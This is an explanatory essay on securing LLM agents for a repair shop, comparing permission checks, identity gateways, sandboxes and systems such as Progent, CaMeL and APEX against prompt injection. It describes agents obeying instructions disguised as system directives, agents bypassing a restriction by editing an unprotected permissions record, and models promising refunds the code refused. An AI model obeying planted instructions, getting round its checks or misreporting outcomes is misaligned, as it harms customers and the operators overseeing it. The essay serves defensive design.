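Ordinary software verifies a customer by emailing a code to the address on a booking. When the visitor enters the code, the software writes the booking number into the session, a record the server keeps for that visitor. The model never sees the code and can't mark a session as verified, so a visitor can't get verified by persuading the model. With six-digit codes and five tries, a visitor has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the code.

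An agent working for a mechanic shouldn't always keep the permissions in the staff column, because it may read fault descriptions in which customers have planted instructions. Under the NCSC's rule, once it has read any description, it should lose those permissions until it starts again with an empty context.

### Taking the booking number from the login

The code could compare the booking number the model supplies with the one in the session, but it is safer not to let the model supply one. The tool for changing a booking would then accept only a date, and the software would fill in the booking number from the session, so the model could not select the neighbour's repair.

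Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested this change in *The Stochastic Deputy*, using an agent for hotel managers and allowing for a hostile user. Each agent acted for someone who had permission to see three hotels but was working on only one. In some trials, the user gave an ordinary business reason for wanting another hotel's figures. When the tool had a field for the hotel, the agents requested the other hotel in 26 of 41 such trials, and the software served every request. When the researchers removed the field, no request for another hotel got through the tool in 56 trials.

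A third version kept the hotel field and added a rule to the prompt. Its 33 trials also produced no leaks, but that result reflects how the tested models behaved and is statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to 10%. With the hotel field and no added rule, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a message disguised as a system directive in all 18 of their trials, while Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 never did. An operator who switches models could therefore lose a protection without changing any code.

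The software in the 26 leaks was working correctly, because the users had permission to see the other hotel. For a customer with one booking, a simple ownership check would stop the same request. Removing the field matters more for people who have access to many records, such as the shop's staff. A customer with two repairs could pick one from a list that the software builds from their own bookings.

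Without a field for the booking number, a mix-up can instead harm the customer making the request. If a customer who has verified booking 104126 asks to move 104127 to Friday, the model may call the tool with Friday's date, and the software will move the customer's own repair, 104126. The software should show the customer the booking and the new date, and wait for them to confirm.

Baig and colleagues also found that checking only the main record isn't enough. In the hotel database, about two-fifths of the links between tables led from one hotel's data to another's at least once. A bicycle repair record might similarly link to a household record that lists somebody else's repairs, so the check has to cover the household record too. Baig and colleagues route every query through one component, because a programmer who adds the check separately to each tool and table will eventually forget one,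 and the missing check will produce no error.

### How much does verified identity add?

A check can limit tools and field values without knowing who the client is, for example by forbidding any refund above $50. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) compared checks that verify the sender's identity with checks that don't, using eleven cases from the two-week study in which non-owners got six agents to disclose emails and delete files. Kodathala judged that an authorisation check could address nine of the cases. A check on tools and field values alone would have blocked four of those nine, and one that also verified the sender would have blocked all nine.

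Kodathala's system gives each user a secret key, which the user's software uses to sign every message. A separate program, the gateway, verifies the signature, looks up the user's role, and allows or refuses each tool call. A message that claims the owner's approval still carries its sender's signature, so the gateway applies the sender's role. The gateway also rejects old messages that someone has copied and resent.

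Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios based on the study. Without the gateway, the models that completed the test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any model, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. Kodathala designed the gateway, chose the scenarios and ran the tests, so this result shows mainly that the rules covered the attacks they were written for. The comparison of four cases with nine is more informative because it isolates the effect of identity.

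The repair shop can't issue secret keys to strangers. Its emailed codes are a weaker substitute, since anyone who can read a customer's email can pass as that customer.

### Keeping the agent from going round the check

An action check protects only the tools that go through it. Kodathala connected the gateway to two existing agent programs without turning off their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and browsing the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. In 12 of the 56 hotel trials without the field, agents with command-line access bypassed the restriction by altering an unprotected record of their permissions.

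A sandbox closes such routes by having the operating system restrict which files a program can open, which other programs it can start and which network addresses it can contact. The shop's agent could run in a sandbox with no command line, where it could reach only the model server and a separate program that runs the five tools. That program would hold the passwords for the booking database and the payment service, apply the permission table, and keep the table where the agent can't change it. Kodathala puts the equivalent program on another machine, which protects it even if an intruder takes over the agent's machine completely.

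A sandbox can't distinguish a permitted request to move the neighbour's repair from a forbidden one, because both travel over the same connection. The shop needs the permission table to check whose booking it is, and the sandbox to make sure every request reaches that table.

### Rules written for each request

The shop's table fits on a page because its agent has only five tools. A personal assistant is harder to restrict with fixed rules. It should send an email when its user asks it to write to Alice, but probably not when the user asks for a summary of unread messages. Researchers have therefore built systems that derive rules from each request.

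*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read the user's request and write a policy, a list of rules about tools and their fields. One rule might allow the agent to search only for emails from Alice. Ordinary code compares every tool call with the policy, applies the rules that forbid before those that allow, and refuses any call that no rule covers. It tells the agent why it refused, so the agent can try another way.

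The policy often has to change during a task, for example when Alice's email turns out to contain a list of jobs. The model proposes the change after reading text that an attacker may have written, so Progent limits what the change can do. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing the old policy refused. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, makes the comparison. Any other change needs approval, and in the team's tests only 6% of changes did.

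The main test was AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in banking, travel, team chat and office work, and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in what the agent reads. With GPT-4o and a simulated user who approved every policy change, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With no changes to the first policy allowed, the rate fell to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

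CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, builds on the code-then-execute design, in which a model turns the user's request into a fixed program. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and also labels every value with its sources and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the labels to a policy function, which allows or denies the call. Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has changed the address. The label records that the address came from the notes, so a policy can block sending a confidential document there.

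According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its scope succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Its policies may reduce task completion by more than that 7-point gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL completed only 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies enforced, about half as many as without them. Some attacks succeeded when the policies were off.

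The overhead also depends on the job. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Input tokens rose by 64%, but output tokens rose about 35-fold, from 13,120 to 456,105.

### Progent on a small self-run model

Most of these results come from large commercial models. Narisetty and colleagues also added Progent to the self-hosted Qwen2.5-7B agent they had tested without a defence. The same small model did the tasks and wrote Progent's policies. They used the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo categories and ran everything three times.

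| Category | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adapted attack | Tasks completed, no defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adapted attack was worded to make the malicious action look like an approved part of the task, so that the model that writes the policy would allow it. It succeeded less often than the ordinary attack, probably because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to the attack's wording as to Progent. The team tested only one such attack template and did not try an automated search using the model's parameters.

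No attack succeeded on the office tasks even without a defence, so including them lowers both averages but doesn't help measure Progent's effect. Without those tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from about 39% to 6%. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools based on checks outside the model, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. They nonetheless report that Progent cut the number of completed tasks by 40% and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model per task.

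At that rate, a booking change would take nearly four minutes on the repair shop's GPU instead of about 15 seconds, and everyone else in the queue would wait longer. Checking the permission table requires no model calls.

### Harder tasks and newer designs

AgentDojo makes systems that plan in advance look good because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* presents 60 tasks that all require such changes, with 560 attack cases. For instance, to complete a purchase, the agent might have to follow an instruction on the checkout page to log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction from outside can't finish such tasks.

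CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues blame its fixed program, which can't accommodate unforeseen steps. Missing policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of its own runs on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each category. Progent completed 3% to 25% of the tasks when there was no attack. With so many tools, the model that wrote its policies often left out ones that the agent would need later.

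*APEX* (2026) describes a newer system that sets its rules before the agent reads any outside text and never changes them. It turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted actions and how to determine each value. If the user asks the agent to pay the cheapest of three invoices, the steps in the contract are to fetch the invoices, pick the lowest and pay it. When the agent tries to pay, the software recalculates which invoice is lowest and refuses a payment that doesn't match. The software also plants decoy values in what the agent reads. If one turns up in a tool call, the agent has used information that the request gave it no reason to use.

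*APEX* also reports new runs of CaMeL and Progent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. The table shows these alongside the results above, all measured while the agents were under attack. In ASB, a second test, the attacker also supplies its own tools.

| Test | Model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CaMeL | 74.9% | 1.1% |
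| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Progent | 77.7% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | APEX | 80.3% | 0% |
| ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | CaMeL | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Progent | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | APEX | 85.1% | 0% |
| Part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Part of AgentDojo | Qwen2.5-7B | Progent | 27.1% | 4.2% |
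| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | None | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | Progent | 5.8% | 1.7% |

The rerun with a newer model was less favourable than the result from Progent's developers, who reported a 3.9% attack success rate on ASB. APEX has had no such outside test, but its developers tried attacks adapted to the defence on three of their six benchmarks, and none succeeded. They acknowledge that a contract can't fully express a request such as "do whatever this email's to-do list says", and AgentDyn contains tasks of this kind.

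The repair shop's jobs are much closer to AgentDojo's, which take about three or four steps with 20 tools, than to AgentDyn's, which take seven steps with 33 tools. So a defence's failures on AgentDyn are a poor guide to how well it would work at the shop.

### When the attacker writes the request

Every result in that table assumes an honest user. Progent states that the user's request is always harmless, and APEX states that the request is trusted. All three systems derive permissions from the request, so they will follow a hostile one. If a client asks for a refund that isn't due, CaMeL's program will include the refund, Progent's policy will allow it and APEX's contract will authorise it.

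Only the parts that don't depend on the request still work against a hostile client. Progent lets an operator write permanent rules that apply to every task, and if those forbid a call, no rule written for a particular request can allow it. But when the permanent rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the rules written for the request apply. An operator who serves strangers should therefore write permanent rules that cover every possible call, which then amount to the shop's permission table. CaMeL's policy functions could also refuse a call based on the client's verified identity, if the operator wrote them that way.

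According to Kodathala, tying permissions to identity works best when the attacker is someone other than the verified user, such as an impostor, but it doesn't stop verified users from misusing their own permissions. Only limits on field values and frequency can restrict that misuse.

*AgentVisor* describes one of the few systems tested on direct injection. A second model checks whether each tool call suits the agent's job, serves the user's request and has the right values in its fields. In tests of seven known attack styles, with 4,900 cases each, the success rate was 83% to 97% without a defence, and AgentVisor reduced it to zero. These attacks tried to switch the model from one language task to another, which is quite different from persuading a shop's agent to give a refund. A client's message may also fool the second model, as it may a guard model. The second model could catch an odd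 request that no fixed rule covers, and would make more sense as an addition to such rules than as a replacement.

Fixed rules, such as a permission table, have an advantage over any model in long conversations because they allow the same actions however pleasant the client has been. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues made simulated customers complete an honest task before attempting an unrelated fraud in the same conversation, the agents' failure rate rose by about 17%. Two existing defences reduced failures by only 8 to 9% on average.

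Code is also better at enforcing exact limits. Pai and Xian include banking cases in which a request satisfies every rule except one, such as a cash limit $10 above the maximum or an account change still inside a 48-hour delay. An agent might let these through, but code can compare the two numbers and block the request. Code can also check facts from earlier in the conversation if the operator stores them. When a customer tells the shop that they missed their appointment, the software could mark the booking, and the mark would still be there when they request a refund an hour later. Somebody has to decide in advance which facts to store, and a model would have to recognise them in the conversation.

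### Wrong rules and permitted harm

An action check enforces the operator's rules even when they are mistaken. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point, because Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. Even a short check can have a flaw. While building the hotel system, Baig and colleagues found that their code treated digits from different scripts as the same number, so permissions that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel.

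Rules can also be too strict. Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven of the attackers' tool calls in AgentDojo's banking tasks, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to someone the user hadn't paid before. At the repair shop, a customer who has changed their email address can't receive a code, and a woman can't move her husband's repair unless he forwards the code to her. The shop could give both customers its phone number.

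A client can also do harm with permitted actions. A verified customer could keep rescheduling a repair to hold the best Saturday slots, which is why the table allows only three changes. Kodathala acknowledges that a series of individually permitted calls can add up to something the operator didn't want. Limits on each tool help with simple repetition, but an operator can only write rules against harmful combinations they have thought of.

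The check doesn't cover what the agent tells people. If the code refuses a refund, the model may still write that the money is on its way, and the shop could be held to that promise, as Air Canada was. Progent and CaMeL also leave misleading text out of their scope. The software could add a line to each reply, taken directly from the records, stating whether there is a refund.

Information can leak through side channels, which are aspects of a system's behaviour that reveal more than intended. If the shop's agent replied "that isn't your booking" to some numbers and "no such booking" to others, a stranger could find out which numbers were real. Giving the same refusal in both cases prevents this leak. The problem is harder for data-tracking systems. Suppose a program books Friday if a private note mentions a holiday and Saturday otherwise. The note's text never reaches the booking, but anyone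 who sees the date learns something about the note. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks themselves, according to Narisetty and colleagues. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that CaMeL can still label a value as trusted when untrusted data determined it in this indirect way, and that untrusted data can steer which branch of the program runs.

### Holding refunds for a person

The permission table never lets the agent pay a refund. When the model calls the refund tool for a verified customer, the software creates a request for the owner to approve or reject. The owner can ask the mechanic about a cancellation that nobody recorded.

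People who approve many requests stop reading them carefully, which is called approval fatigue. Narisetty and colleagues warn that asking a person to confirm actions also gives an attacker someone else to deceive. Shi and colleagues ask the user less often, only when a policy expands, but acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong expansion can undo the protection.

The repair shop probably gets few enough refund requests for the owner to read each one. It can keep the number low by allowing only one open request per verified booking, so a script can't flood the owner with false claims. If the model summarizes the case for the owner, a client who has convinced the model may convince the owner through that summary. The approval page should therefore take the booking's history, the amount paid and any earlier requests straight from the records, and show the client's own words separately.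 The refund should go back to the card that paid for the repair, with no field for the model to enter another destination.
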